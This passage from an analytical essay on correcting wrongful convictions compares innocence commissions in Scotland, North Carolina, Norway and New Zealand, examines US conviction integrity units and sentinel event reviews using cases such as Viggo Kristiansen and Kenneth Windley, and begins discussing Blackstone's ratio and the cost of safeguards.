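The Law Commission provisionally proposed in 2025 that the CCRC should refer cases according to its own view of whether a conviction may be unsafe. APPEAL's *Response to Law Commission Issues Paper* (2023) had asked for a test of this kind, and the test used by Scotland's commission already depends less on predicting the court's decision. The change would matter most when the CCRC doubts a verdict but expects the court to uphold it. Suppose the commissioners think a prisoner has a 40% chance of being innocent, but because the new evidence is thin, they think the court has only a 5% chance of finding the conviction unsafe. They would probably not refer the case under the present test but would under the proposed one, and the appeal would then have a 95% chance of failing unless the court changed its approach.

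Supporters could reply that the court is unlikely to change while it never has to consider such cases. If the CCRC kept referring cases that it had investigated and believed doubtful, the judges might reconsider, and would at least have to put their reasons on record. They might also start to take referrals less seriously. According to The Justice Gap, Lewis told a conference of appeal lawyers that she did not expect a flood of hopeless referrals, but accepted that people whom the CCRC had already refused might well apply again. Applications are already at a record level, and the repeat applications would compete with them for staff.

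A new test would do less for somebody in Malkinson's position in 2012. If the commissioners believe the trial's account, they will think the conviction is safe and refuse for that reason, instead of because they expect the court to uphold it. The new test would help only if forming their own view also led them to collect the evidence again from the beginning. A rule requiring the CCRC to obtain the full police file whenever identity is in dispute would address that more directly, without a new referral test.

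The Law Commission planned to publish its final recommendations in 2026. By early December it had apparently not done so, and the CCRC was still applying the real possibility test.

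## Innocence commissions in Scotland, North Carolina, Norway and New Zealand

England is debating whether its commission should have to predict what the appeal court will do. Other places have tried different arrangements. Scotland opened a commission in 1999, two years after England, followed by Norway in 2004, North Carolina in 2007 and New Zealand in 2020. All four can investigate finished cases themselves, but they differ in whom they will help and in what must happen before a conviction is overturned.

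| | Scotland | North Carolina | Norway | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Anyone convicted, normally after a failed appeal | Living people convicted of a felony in a state court who say they had no part in it | Anyone whose conviction is final | Any living convicted person; a missed appeal counts against the application |
| New evidence | Not an absolute requirement | Required | Usually required | Not required, but it counts |
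| Test for acting | A miscarriage of justice may have occurred, and a referral is in the interests of justice | Enough evidence of innocence to justify a hearing before judges | New evidence or a new circumstance that seems capable of leading to an acquittal or a much lighter sentence | A referral is in the interests of justice |
| Final decision | High Court of Justiciary | Three judges, who must agree | The commission reopens the case; a different court retries it | An appeal court |
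| Who appoints and funds it | The monarch, on ministers' advice; Scottish government | The state's chief justice and the chief judge of its Court of Appeals; state legislature and federal grants | The government; state budget | The government; justice budget |

Neither part of the Scottish test requires the commissioners to predict how the court will rule, although a referral with no hope of success would hardly be in the interests of justice. New Zealand's commission must by law consider the appeal's prospects along with other matters, such as whether the courts have already dealt with the argument. In England, the test itself is a prediction of how the appeal will go.

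### Scotland and New Zealand

In Scotland a legal officer first checks whether an application deserves a full investigation, and the commission's board decides whether to go ahead. The Scottish Criminal Cases Review Commission's *Business Plan 2026-27* (2026) reports 3,716 applications and 169 referrals up to 31 March 2026. The High Court had decided 153 of the referred cases and allowed 100 of the appeals (65%), close to the English commission's long-run rate.

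The Scottish commission decides cases quickly. It concluded 232 cases in 2025–26, 34 of them after a full investigation, and referred five. At the end of that year it had no case more than 12 months old, while the much larger English commission had over 100 that were more than two years old. The Scottish commission had 12 staff and a budget of about £1.4 million. Only £8,000 of that was for investigation costs beyond salaries and overheads, which would not buy much forensic testing. Applicants can respond to a provisional refusal, but in five years only one response changed the outcome. This may be because the first decisions were nearly always right, or because it is hard to change people's minds when they have just written down their reasons for refusing.

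New Zealand's commission, Te Kāhui Tātari Ture, expected far fewer applications than it got. It received 308 in its first two years, and 218 of them were still unresolved in June 2022. Three years later, 81 of those early cases were still open, according to its *Annual Report 2024/2025*. By July 2026, the commission had completed 414 reviews and made six referrals, one of which concerned only the sentence, according to its *Monthly Report* (2026). Another 263 applications were open, 27 of them under full investigation.

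A small budget alone does not explain the New Zealand commission's record. In 2024–25 it had 25 employees and spent NZ$5.2 million while completing 98 cases, or about NZ$53,000 per case. Scotland's 2025–26 budget is about £6,100 per case, roughly a quarter as much at recent exchange rates. Some of the difference comes from the New Zealand commission's wider role. Its staff visited all 18 prisons that year to tell people about its work, and it can also investigate practices that might cause miscarriages of justice in many cases, though it had not finished any such inquiry by June 2025.

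### North Carolina's hearings

North Carolina's commission grew out of a study group set up in 2003. According to North Carolina Indigent Defense Services (2026), the problems the group wanted to solve included the large number of motions from convicted people and the difficulty of spotting the credible ones. The resulting commission considers only claims of complete innocence. It doesn't take cases from prisoners who admit killing somebody but say it was manslaughter, not murder, or from those whose only complaint is an unfair trial.

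A claim goes through four stages:

1. The director decides, normally within two weeks, whether the claim meets the legal criteria. Staff reject more than 60% of cases for reasons such as that the jury already heard the evidence or that the complaint is only about procedure.
2. Staff collect records, interview witnesses and search for physical evidence. A claimant whose case reaches a formal inquiry has to cooperate fully and give up legal privileges, so the investigation may turn up proof of guilt.
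3. Staff present what they found to eight commissioners: a judge, a prosecutor, a defence lawyer, a sheriff, a victims' advocate, a member of the public and two others. Five must agree that there is enough evidence of innocence to justify review by judges. If the claimant pleaded guilty, all eight must agree.
4. Three judges hold a hearing at which a prosecutor can oppose the claim. They clear the claimant only if all three find "clear and convincing evidence" of innocence.

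By the end of 2025, the North Carolina Innocence Inquiry Commission had received 4,296 claims, held 20 hearings and contributed to 16 exonerations. Some of those exonerations came through ordinary court motions and governor's pardons that relied on the commission's investigations, so 16 out of 20 is not the success rate of its hearings.

At the last stage in North Carolina, the usual burden of proof is reversed, and the prisoner must convince three judges that he is innocent. A Scottish or English appeal court can quash a conviction because it is doubtful. If new evidence left a 60% chance that a prisoner was innocent, no jury should convict him, but he would probably lose before the three judges.

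Christopher Bryant, Jermal Tolliver, Nathan Cauthen and Rayshawn Banner confessed to a killing as teenagers and later withdrew their confessions. In 2020, North Carolina's commission sent their cases to a three-judge panel, which rejected them in 2022. The men then filed an ordinary motion, based partly on the commission's investigation and partly on procedural complaints that the commission does not consider. A judge granted the motion and dismissed the charges in September 2025, and the state's Court of Appeals is reviewing that ruling.

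### Viggo Kristiansen's seven requests

In May 2000 somebody raped and killed eight-year-old Stine Sofie Sørstrønen and ten-year-old Lena Sløgedal Paulsen in Baneheia, a wooded park in the Norwegian city of Kristiansand. Jan Helge Andersen admitted taking part but blamed the attack mainly on his friend Viggo Kristiansen. Andersen received 19 years in prison for one of the murders. Kristiansen, who always denied any involvement, received 21 years of preventive detention, which Norwegian courts can extend for as long as they consider the prisoner dangerous.

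Andersen was the kind of witness that American accomplice rules are meant for, since he gained by portraying someone else as the leader. A DNA result that the prosecution took as proof of two attackers seemed to support his account. The courts convicted Kristiansen even though records showed that his phone had connected through a mast that, according to phone engineers, did not cover the place where the girls died.

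Norway set up its commission partly to make it easier to ask for a case to be reopened. Previously, these requests went to the courts. The commission is independent, the ministry can't instruct it in individual cases, and it can order a retrial without first persuading an appeal court. Norsk Presseforbund (2023), the Norwegian press association, reports that the commission refused Kristiansen six times. In February 2021 it granted his seventh request by three votes to two.

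Oslo police then carried out a fairly extensive new investigation. Riksadvokaten (2022), the office of Norway's chief prosecutor, explained that it had to decide whether to prosecute again independently of all earlier conclusions by prosecutors, courts and the commission. It found no basis for a new prosecution, and a court acquitted Kristiansen on 15 December 2022, after he had spent about 20 years in custody. The justice minister called the case "the biggest legal scandal in Norwegian history" (NewsInEnglish.no, *Justice minister expects huge claim after Baneheia scandal*, 2022). Prosecutors came to believe that Andersen had acted alone, and in 2023 they asked for his case to be reopened too (NewsInEnglish.no, *Prosecutors want to reopen Baneheia case*, 2023).

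This is a reason to doubt that England's commission would catch more errors if it stopped deferring to the appeal court, since Norway's commission had no appeal court to defer to. The Norwegian test does ask whether new evidence could lead to an acquittal, so a reviewer still has to predict how a trial would go, and one who finds Andersen's story convincing will predict a conviction. The thorough reinvestigation came only after the commission had reopened the case. Before that, Kristiansen had to raise enough doubt with the existing evidence, much of which the police had gathered when they already believed Andersen.

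Six refusals are much stronger evidence of guilt if the reviews are independent than if later reviewers follow the first. Suppose that an independent reviewer would recognise a wrongful conviction half the time and would always refuse a guilty applicant. Six independent refusals would then be 64 times as likely if the prisoner was guilty as if he was innocent. If each later reviewer just followed the first, all six together would be only twice as likely. The later reviews of Kristiansen's case did not just follow the first, and one eventually reached a different result. But the commission was judging its own earlier work, and prosecutors had given their views on his requests. The chief prosecutor's office noted in 2022 that critics had attacked those statements as well as the original investigation.

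SKUP's *Prosessen mot Viggo Kristiansen* (2022), a Norwegian journalist's account of his book on the case, accuses the commission of fighting against reopening until the 2021 vote. The journalist had campaigned on the case, but parliament's justice committee also raised concerns. In a report published by Stortinget (2023), the committee wrote that the handling of the case gave reason to question the commission's structure, and asked for an especially thorough examination of it. By then the government had appointed an inquiry into the police, prosecutors, courts, experts and commission.

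In Gjenopptakelseskommisjonen's *Årsrapport 2023* (2024), the commission's leader, Kamilla Silseth, called for clear rules on storing forensic evidence. She also wanted courts to record testimony, which the law already generally requires. She wrote that the commission had raised these problems repeatedly since it began.

### Who can stop the work

Even when a government has no say in an innocence commission's individual decisions, it can control whether the commission has the money to make them. North Carolina's commission began with three staff and $310,000 a year. By 2025 it had 13 staff and a budget of $1.6 million, according to George (2025), *NC commission that investigates wrongful convictions could be eliminated*.

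In April 2025 three judges unanimously cleared Clarence Roberts, a Fayetteville man who had served 12 years for murder. On the day he was released, the state Senate voted 31–16 for a $32.6 billion budget that gave North Carolina's innocence commission no money. CityView's *Abolishing Innocence* noted that he was the sixteenth person exonerated through the commission's work and might be the last. Miller's *NC Senate wants to cut the state's innocence commission* (2025) reported that lawmakers argued the commission wasn't worth the money in a year of cuts.

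The North Carolina commission's cost per exoneration is high. It would be about $1.9 million for each of the 16 if the state had paid $1.6 million every year since 2007, though it paid far less at first. But the money also pays for investigating claims that turn out to be false, which a state has to do to find out which prisoners are innocent. The commission's staff say they often confirm that a conviction was right, and for that reason they want to rename it the North Carolina Postconviction Review Commission.

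The commission was still operating in January 2026, when it reported that one of its main activities in 2025 had been "preserving its existence". Staff lobbying for their jobs have less time for cases, and an office that depends on legislators for its survival may become wary of claims that would anger police or prosecutors, though nothing in the commission's record proves that this has happened.

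The other commissions have also faced some financial pressure, though nobody has proposed abolishing them. New Zealand's government cut its commission's funding from about NZ$5.2 million to NZ$4.9 million in 2024–25, while ministers wanted the backlog cleared. Scotland's commission received £40,000 less than its forecast need for 2026–27, after applications had more than doubled in four years. Norway gave its commission a permanent funding increase in 2023, which Gjenopptakelseskommisjonen's *Årsrapport 2022* (2023) described as absolutely decisive for the commission's work.

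Placing a commission outside the capital or appointing members from many professions can also help. Te Kāhui Tātari Ture's *Statement of Intent 2025-2029* (2025) explains that New Zealand put its office in Hamilton to mark its distance from the government and the senior courts. North Carolina's commissioners include a prosecutor and a sheriff, who may have voted for a claim before it reaches the judges, so the claim is harder to dismiss as the work of activists. The mixed membership also means that a claimant who pleaded guilty can lose because one of the eight commissioners disagrees.

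### Reading the referral rates

Scotland's commission has referred 4.6% of the cases it has concluded, and New Zealand's about 1.4%. North Carolina has held 20 hearings on 4,296 claims, about one for every 215. In its first ten years, Norway's commission received 1,675 requests and reopened 197 cases, about 12%. In 2024 it decided 263 and reopened 84.

Much of the gap comes from who applies and what the figures count. New Zealand closed 121 applications because the applicant could still use the ordinary appeal process, and Scotland also expects people to appeal first. Norway's figures include disputes about sentences. In 2025 its commission, Gjenopptakelseskommisjonen, decided a request from a woman convicted of premeditated murder who wanted more time taken off her sentence because prison staff had unlawfully strip-searched her. North Carolina's commission would have had no power to consider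 it. New Zealand's first successful referral concerned a man whom the courts had convicted as an adult over something that happened when he was 15. Te Kāhui Tātari Ture's *Criminal Cases Review Commission Receives 500th Application* reports that the High Court set aside his convictions, which corrected an error but has no bearing on whether he did what he was convicted of.

Two commissions that judge cases equally well will have different referral rates if a larger share of one's applicants were wrongly convicted. Suppose that each commission refers 80% of wrongful convictions and 1% of sound ones. If 10 in 100 applicants to the first were wrongly convicted, it will refer about nine of every 100, and about 90% of its referrals will be wrongful convictions. If only one in 100 applicants to the second was wrongly convicted, it will refer about two of every 100, and fewer than half of its referrals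 will be wrongful convictions. A critic might call the second commission timid because it refers so few cases and careless because so many of its referrals are sound convictions, although it judges cases as well as the first.

Changes within one commission are just as hard to interpret. Scotland's commission referred 5.3% of the cases it concluded before April 2021 and 2.5% of those since. It may have become stricter, or it may be receiving more weak applications now that the total has risen from 98 a year to 240. A court ruling can also change the rate. In November 2025 the UK Supreme Court held that the way Scottish courts had restricted defence evidence in sexual offence trials risked making those trials unfair. By the end of March the commission was reviewing 20 cases affected by the ruling. If it refers most of them, its referral rate will rise sharply even if its investigations have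 not improved.

Success rates in court are no better a guide, as the English figures showed. A fairer test would give two commissions the same closed files, including some whose outcomes later evidence had proved wrong, and count how many of those each one spotted. Nobody seems to have tried this. Until somebody does, refusals that later prove wrong, like the six in Kristiansen's case, reveal more about a commission's weaknesses than its yearly totals do.

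### Canada's commission

Canada has so far left these decisions to a politician, as England did before 1997. A convicted person applies to the justice minister, who can order a new trial or send the case to an appeal court. According to Department of Justice Canada, there must be a reasonable basis to conclude that a miscarriage of justice "likely occurred".

In December 2024 Canada's Parliament passed a law to move the review of possible wrongful convictions from the justice minister to an independent commission. The law is named after David Milgaard, who spent 23 years in prison for a murder he did not commit, and his mother Joyce, who campaigned for him. The commission will need reasonable grounds to believe only that a miscarriage of justice "may have occurred" and that acting would be in the interests of justice. This test is close to Scotland's. Like Norway's commission, it will be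 able to order a new trial. It had not begun work by January 2026, and until it does, applications go to the minister.

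## Conviction integrity units and reviews of what went wrong

Few American prisoners have access to anything like North Carolina's commission, but many can apply to the office that prosecuted them. Conviction integrity units, teams inside prosecutors' offices that re-examine the office's own finished cases, now receive hundreds of claims a year. In *Conviction Review Units*, Hollway (2016) describes their work as reviewing the facts of a conviction outside court when a claim of innocence is plausible.

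A conviction integrity unit has to decide whether a conviction was wrong, and it can do that without finding out why the police, both sets of lawyers, the judge and the jury all missed the error. Explaining why they missed it takes a different kind of review, which few places have tried.

### How a unit reviews a case

Craig Watkins became district attorney of Dallas County, Texas, in 2007 and set up a conviction integrity unit that year. A few offices had done similar work before, but Dallas became the model. The county's laboratory had kept biological samples from old cases, so Watkins's staff could test claims that would have been hopeless in most places. Working with a Texas innocence organisation, they reviewed more than 400 cases in which prisoners had asked for DNA testing.

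Hollway told Fromson (2016) that more than half of the existing conviction integrity units had started in the previous two years. But few units were overturning many convictions. According to the Innocence Project's *Conviction Integrity Units* (2016), nearly 90% of the exonerations that units had produced came from just four counties.

AP's *New York man freed after 19 years in prison* (2026) describes a Brooklyn case with no DNA evidence to settle it. In 2005 two thieves followed Gerald Ross, aged 70, home from a post office, put him in a chokehold and took his money orders. Kenneth Windley used one of them, worth $542.77, to buy a stove for his mother. Windley said he had bought the money order at a discount from two acquaintances. Ross picked him out from photographs and then from a live lineup, both at least six weeks after the robbery. A jury convicted Windley in 2007, and the judge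 sentenced him to 20 years to life because of his earlier felonies.

1. **Intake.** A unit first looks for a plausible claim and something to investigate. A friend and private investigators had identified the two acquaintances and persuaded them to come forward. Both swore that they had robbed Ross without Windley.
2. **Reinvestigation.** Prosecutors interviewed the two men and checked their records. Both were in prison for other robberies, in which the victims were men in their 60s or older whom somebody had followed home from Brooklyn banks and cheque-cashing offices in 2005 and 2006.
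3. **Sharing the file.** Hollway recommends giving the prisoner's lawyers the file and any new evidence as it comes in, letting them test physical evidence, and having an outsider check anything the unit withholds.
4. **Decision.** The Brooklyn prosecutors concluded that a jury that knew who the two men were would probably have had a reasonable doubt.
5. **Court.** A prosecutor can't cancel a conviction, so the office and Windley's lawyers jointly asked a judge to throw it out. The judge did so and dismissed the case.

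The second step mattered most because the confessions alone could be doubted. The two men risked little by confessing, since it was too late to charge them, and a friend of Windley's had helped to find them. But the crimes they had already been convicted of matched the attack on Ross, and Windley's supporters had no part in those convictions.

The original case had looked convincing because police could trace the money order to Windley, who had given the shop his name, address and driver's licence. But this proved only that he had used the money order, which he admitted, and a robber might have avoided identifying himself. The trace also led police to show Windley's picture to Ross, who may then have picked him out of the live lineup from memory of the photograph.

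Hollway wants units to ask for a conviction to be overturned when there is clear and convincing evidence of innocence, or when the unit no longer believes the evidence proves guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. The second standard is far easier for a prisoner to meet than the test North Carolina's three-judge panels apply.

Even when a unit is convinced that a prisoner is innocent, the court may not act. In 2019 the St Louis prosecutor's unit concluded that Lamar Johnson was innocent of a 1994 murder. Missouri's attorney general opposed the prosecutor's request for a new trial, and in 2021 the state's Supreme Court ruled against it on procedural grounds. The legislature then passed a law allowing such requests, and a judge freed Johnson in 2023, after nearly 28 years in prison. NYU Law's *Exoneration* (2026) reports that attacks on this work have come from longer-serving prosecutors, judges,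 state attorneys general and politicians rather than from the communities that the units serve.

### What Hollway's study found

Hollway directs a centre at the University of Pennsylvania that studies errors in criminal justice. For his 2016 study, he interviewed and surveyed the heads of 19 conviction integrity units, according to The Society Pages. Each office had designed its unit independently, often in response to a handful of cases, and very few had written procedures.

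He recommends that a unit report directly to the elected prosecutor and stay separate from the lawyers who defend the office's convictions on appeal. Its leader should have worked as both a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, and at least one outside defence lawyer should help choose and investigate cases. Nobody who worked on the original prosecution should take part in the decision. The unit should accept claims from people who pleaded guilty and let them apply again if they find new evidence.

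Hollway turned this advice into a checklist for spotting units that exist for show, which he calls "Conviction Review In Name Only". None of the units he studied gave every answer he wanted, although he thought most were sincere. His evidence came mainly from people describing their own units, and he didn't test whether units that follow his advice find more wrongful convictions. The recommendations are sensible, but it is still unknown which matter most.

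### Who secures exonerations, and why the total fell

The National Registry of Exonerations counted 147 exonerations in its first report on 2024. Conviction integrity units helped in 62 of them and innocence organisations in 53.

| Who took part | Exonerations in 2024 |
|---|---|
| A conviction integrity unit, without an innocence organisation | 40 |
| An innocence organisation, without a unit | 31 |
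| Both | 22 |
| Neither | 54 |

Some of the 62 exonerations would probably have happened anyway, since a prisoner whose lawyers already have strong evidence may win in court without the prosecutor's help. The Registry acknowledges this, but notes that the yearly number of exonerations involving neither a unit nor an innocence organisation has stayed fairly stable since 1989. It thinks the growth of units and innocence organisations explains at least part of the rise in exonerations over the past 10 to 15 years.

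The total then fell to 97 exonerations in 2025, the lowest figure in any annual report since the 87 for 2013, according to the Registry's next report, quoted in The Charles Smith Blog's *National Registry of Exonerations* (2026). Exonerations discovered late added 11 to the 2024 count within a year. A similar rate would bring the 2025 count to about 104, closing only a little of the gap.

Drug cases explain another part of the drop. In 2024 the courts cleared 17 people in Houston whose convictions were connected to one corrupt narcotics officer. Without them the 2024 count would have been 130, so they account for at most a third of the drop.

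The Registry had also warned that the 2024 elections brought new head prosecutors to Los Angeles, Chicago and Houston, all of which had active units. Chicago is the best-documented example. *Denying Innocence*, an investigation by the Chicago newsroom Injustice Watch, found that the Cook County unit had cleared nobody in the first ten months under the new state's attorney, Eileen O'Neill Burke. The unit had also shrunk by half. But Cook County had only 17 exonerations in 2024, and Levy reproduces the Registry's account of six men cleared in 2025 over a single Chicago murder. The county's total therefore fell by at most 11, and the rest of the national drop must have happened elsewhere or by chance.

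Funding cuts may limit what these units can do in future. Minnesota's attorney general is closing a statewide unit after the US Justice Department declined to renew its grant. FOX 9's *Hope lost* reports that the unit had screened more than 1,000 cases and issued findings in four. It also reports that an innocence organisation working in the state lost a $600,000 federal grant.

### Prosecutors judging their own office

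One objection to these units is that the office under suspicion decides whether it made a mistake. The Appeal quotes Phil Locke, an adviser to the Ohio Innocence Project, who expects prosecutors to overturn the worst cases, take the credit and leave the rest. *The Indelible Flaws of Conviction Integrity Units*, a law review article, argues that the exonerations make prosecutors look trustworthy while misconduct in their offices continues.

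Cook County's unit shows that a productive unit can still miss many wrongful convictions. Before Burke took office, it had cleared more people than any other in the country, mostly in drug cases that involved a corrupt police sergeant, Ronald Watts. Yet Injustice Watch found 21 people who were exonerated after the unit had rejected them or left them waiting for years. In four of those cases, a prosecutor in the unit had helped build the original case or was married to someone who had. The office said it had kept those prosecutors away from the review.

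The unit now seems to demand more evidence. In the Chicago Justice Project interview *The Conviction Integrity Unit Under Eileen O’Neill Burke*, Injustice Watch reporter Dan Hinkel said that the office was unlikely to support an innocence claim without definitive proof such as DNA. Prosecutors have some reason to distrust a witness who changes his story years later, because he may be lying now or acting under pressure. But if the culprit left no DNA, requiring it blocks true claims as well as false ones, and such a rule would have kept Windley in prison.

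The number of exonerations alone is a poor test of a unit. New York Focus (2025), a news site that spent a year investigating New York's 17 county units, found that Brooklyn's had supported 42 exonerations and Manhattan's 17, while nearly half had supported none. Suppose a small county's unit receives 200 applications, each applicant has a 1% chance of being innocent, and the unit has a 50% chance of recognising each innocent one. It would have about a 37% chance of clearing nobody. Several units with no exonerations could therefore be honest and competent, but luck and small numbers seem unlikely to explain why almost half have none.

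New York Focus reports that New York's conviction integrity units turned away most of the applicants it identified either without a review or without explaining the result of one. Applicants who get no reasons, and their lawyers, can't tell whether the unit investigated the right thing. Prison Legal News' *Rejected by Conviction Integrity Unit, 27 New York Prisoners Exonerated Anyway* (2025) reports the known cases in which a unit rejected someone who was later exonerated.

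Prosecutors are also poor judges of their own part in an error. New York Focus' *When Conviction Integrity Units Exonerate the Innocent, Prosecutors Escape Blame* (2025) found credible allegations of misconduct by prosecutors in half of the exonerations it analysed. Officials acknowledged improper behaviour by prosecutors in less than 20% and police mistakes in nearly 60%. Some of the allegations may be unfounded, so the true gap may be smaller. In one Brooklyn case, the unit's report on the killing of a subway token clerk named the police officers more than 500 times and no prosecutors, according to New York Focus. An expert hired by the unit later strongly criticised one prosecutor's tactics. The office replied that the prosecutors' names were publicly available.

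### Asking why everyone missed the error

After a plane crash, American investigators look for every cause they can find, including those the pilot could not control. Hospitals do something similar after a sentinel event, an unexpected death or serious injury that may point to a weakness in the whole system. In the 2010s the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, began testing this method, called a sentinel event review, on criminal cases.

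1. Every agency involved sends people who can speak for it and change its practices.
2. They agree that the review will not punish anyone.
3. They combine their records into one timeline, showing what each person knew at each point.
4. For each decision that took the case in the wrong direction, they ask why it seemed reasonable at the time and what could have stopped it.
5. They recommend changes, give each one to an agency, and check later whether it worked.

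Philadelphia reviewed what went wrong in the Lex Street case. In December 2000, gunmen shot ten people in a West Philadelphia house, killing seven. Police arrested four men, including Jermel Lewis, who had confessed. The four spent about 18 months in jail awaiting trial, facing possible death sentences. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2002 and later convicted other men.

The review team included police, prosecutors, public defenders and the courts, with Hollway's centre as the neutral organiser. The "no blame" step was easier than it would be in a fresh case, because more than ten years had passed and the city had settled the men's lawsuit. But officers retire and memories fade during such a long delay.

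In such a case, reviewers have to use the timeline to explain the 18 months in jail as well as the arrests. Lewis's confession is relevant to both, because a confession can make police suspect his companions and can also make later evidence against other people seem less important. An inquiry into blame could stop at the detectives who took the confession, but in a sentinel event review, reviewers also have to examine why it satisfied the prosecutors and what a defence lawyer or judge would have needed to challenge it.

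A recording of the interrogation would have helped all of them. Philadelphia's police began recording the questioning of murder suspects only in 2014, about 12 years after the case collapsed. A review held in 2003 might have led to that change sooner. No jury convicted the four, which makes Lex Street a near miss. Aviation investigators value near misses because they result from the same weaknesses as crashes and are more common.

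A single review can't show which causes are common. Kim Rossmo, a criminologist and former detective, and Joycelyn Pollock compared 50 wrongful convictions and other failed investigations in *Confirmation Bias and Other Systemic Causes of Wrongful Convictions* (2019), mapping how the causes in each case led to one another. Failures usually had several causes, and confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits an existing belief, was among the most important. It often followed a rush to judgment, after which investigators interpreted new evidence with their existing suspect in mind.

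This agrees with the experiments on coherence, but the study has no comparison group of successful investigations. Suppose detectives settle on a suspect early in 80% of failed investigations and 60% of successful ones. Settling early would then be only 1.3 times as common in the failures, and a department that forbade it would disrupt many sound investigations to prevent a few failures.

Brooklyn's prosecutors examined their own record in *426 Years* (2020), a report produced with the Innocence Project and a private law firm. The title is the total time that 25 wrongly convicted people served. The report checks each conviction for problems such as unreliable confessions, doubtful witnesses and withheld evidence. The Yeshiva World notes that it drew partly on confidential case files, unsealed by a court, that outside researchers rarely see.

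The report covers the first 25 exonerations the unit supported, so it leaves out convictions the unit wrongly refused to reopen. Explaining those refusals might be more useful to the unit. Brooklyn's review also wasn't a full sentinel event review, because the police and the courts did not help write it. An outside partner makes it harder for prosecutors to excuse their own mistakes, but it can't explain what a detective was thinking or commit the police to a change.

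### Lawsuits, blame and follow-up

Officials may not speak frankly in a review if an exonerated person's lawyers can use their words. American governments have paid exonerated people more than $4.6 billion since 1989, by the Registry's count. According to the Chicago Crusader, this liability affects certificates of innocence, which Illinois courts grant and which help their holders sue the city. Under Burke, Cook County prosecutors have objected to 82% of the requests on which they have taken a position, compared with 25% for people exonerated during her predecessor's second term. The difference may be partly because the earlier group included many of Watts's victims, whose innocence few people disputed.

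Kevin Jackson's case is harder to explain that way. The office's own reinvestigation had found significant evidence that somebody else was the shooter, but in September 2025 the office argued that Jackson had not shown he was more likely innocent than guilty. CBS News' *Cook County State's Attorney Eileen O'Neill Burke is fighting innocence claims* reports that the office paid an outside law firm more than $50,000 in four months to contest his request.

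Federal law partly addresses the fear of lawsuits in aviation by keeping the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about a crash out of civil trials while leaving the underlying facts available. A similar law could protect what officials say in a sentinel event review, but it should not let them keep the facts secret. If a team learns that a detective fed details to one suspect, everyone else who confessed to him needs to know. More than 50 people were wrongly convicted because of misconduct by the Chicago detective Reynaldo Guevara and his partner, so hiding one finding could leave dozens of others in prison.

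Another objection is that some people deserve blame. Officials had committed misconduct in most of the 2025 exonerations, and treating a detective who beat a confession out of someone as one cause among many would be unjust to the victim. *A judge said Queens prosecutors hid evidence* (Kost, 2026) follows the case of George Bell and two other men, who spent a combined total of nearly 75 years in prison. In 2021 a judge found that prosecutors had deliberately hidden evidence. A disciplinary committee has since closed the complaints against seven prosecutors in a five-sentence letter, citing "insufficient evidence" and giving no reasoning. The three men have won more than $60 million from the city and state.

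Hollway recommends that a unit have a written policy for reporting misconduct to the proper authorities, and that a separate review look for the conditions that allowed the error. This is reasonable, because punishing Guevara would not explain why prosecutors and judges accepted his cases for years. But it depends on a disciplinary system that works. Where complaints end like Bell's, a promise not to blame anyone in the review may mean that nobody faces consequences.

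Few reviews check whether their recommendations worked. The Dutch reforms after the Schiedam case were also hard to evaluate because nobody had measured tunnel vision beforehand. In aviation, the safety board publicly records how each recipient has responded to its recommendations, and crashes are hard to miss. Wrongful convictions usually take many years to surface, so it would take a decade or more for exonerations to show whether a reform made today had prevented errors.

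A review team can measure earlier steps instead. Windley, for example, gave prosecutors the nicknames of the two men and some information about their real names early in his case. Brooklyn's reviewers could count how often a defendant names another suspect and how often an investigator looks for that person before trial.

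## The cost of safeguards in wrongful acquittals

Looking early for the two men Windley named would have taken Brooklyn's detectives some time, but it would not have freed anyone guilty. Other safeguards do free guilty people. For example, if a judge excludes a true confession because it was not recorded, the robber who made it may go free and rob someone else. Any evaluation of such a safeguard has to count these victims as well as the innocent people it spares.

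### What Blackstone's ratio leaves open

In the 1760s the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer". Lawyers often quote him to explain why criminal courts demand proof beyond reasonable doubt, but his ratio doesn't determine how sure a court must be.

Suppose a court tries 1,000 defendants, 50 of them innocent. If it convicts all 50 and frees 500 of the 950 guilty ones, it matches Blackstone's ratio of ten guilty people freed for each innocent person convicted, but it gets 550 verdicts wrong, more than the 500 expected from tossing a coin. A court that convicts one innocent person and frees ten guilty ones has the same ratio with only 11 errors. The standard of proof affects the ratio of errors, but so do the quality of the evidence and the number of innocent people on trial.

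The ratio gives a standard of proof only if it compares harms, so that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. In 1968 the American law professor John Kaplan reasoned that a court should convict when the expected harm of acquitting is greater than the expected harm of convicting:

standard of proof = 1 ÷ (1 + harm of a wrongful acquittal ÷ harm of a wrongful conviction)

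Blackstone's ratio of ten to one gives a standard of proof of about 91%, and Voltaire's ratio of two to one gives 67%. Blackstone's maxim doesn't explain why the number should be ten, and Findley (2018), in *Reducing Error in the Criminal Justice System*, treats the maxim as a statement of values that nobody should put into a formula.

### One safeguard and 1,000 defendants

In the first section's invented example, a court convicts 80 in 100 guilty defendants and 20 in 100 innocent ones. A safeguard that only makes the court more cautious lowers these figures to 66 and 10, so 14 more in every 100 guilty defendants are acquitted. A safeguard that helps the court distinguish guilty from innocent defendants lowers the second figure to 10 without changing the first.

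| Per 1,000 defendants | 5% innocent | 20% innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent people convicted without the safeguard | 10 | 40 |
| Innocent people whom either safeguard spares | 5 | 20 |
| Extra guilty people freed by more caution | 133 | 112 |
| Extra guilty people freed by better discrimination | 0 | 0 |
| Guilty people freed per innocent person spared, with more caution | 27 | 6 |

Someone willing to free up to ten guilty people to spare one innocent person would reject the cautious safeguard in the first group and adopt it in the second. The choice changes when about 12% of a group is innocent. Nobody knows the real share of innocent people, which probably varies by type of crime.

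The safeguard that improves discrimination is worth having in both groups. A court could even use the improvement to convict more guilty people. In the bell-curve model behind these figures, it could convict 90 in 100 guilty defendants instead of 80 while still convicting 20 in 100 innocent ones.

### Laudan's argument

The American philosopher Larry Laudan thought that lawyers had neglected the guilty people whom courts set free. Laudan (2015), in *When the ‘Not-Guilty’ Falsely Pass for Innocent*, counted more than two dozen careful studies of false convictions and virtually no well-designed study of false acquittals. He and the law professor Ronald Allen had argued in "Deadly Dilemmas" (2008) that the usual remedies for false convictions increase the risk of becoming a crime victim, which they already considered grave. Laudan (2018), in *Different Strokes for Different Folks*, gives the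 argument in numbers:

1. The law should minimise harm to innocent people, whether a court causes it by convicting them or a criminal causes it by attacking them.
2. False acquittals, which for Laudan include charges that prosecutors drop against guilty people, are far more common than false convictions. He thinks about 3% of convictions are false.
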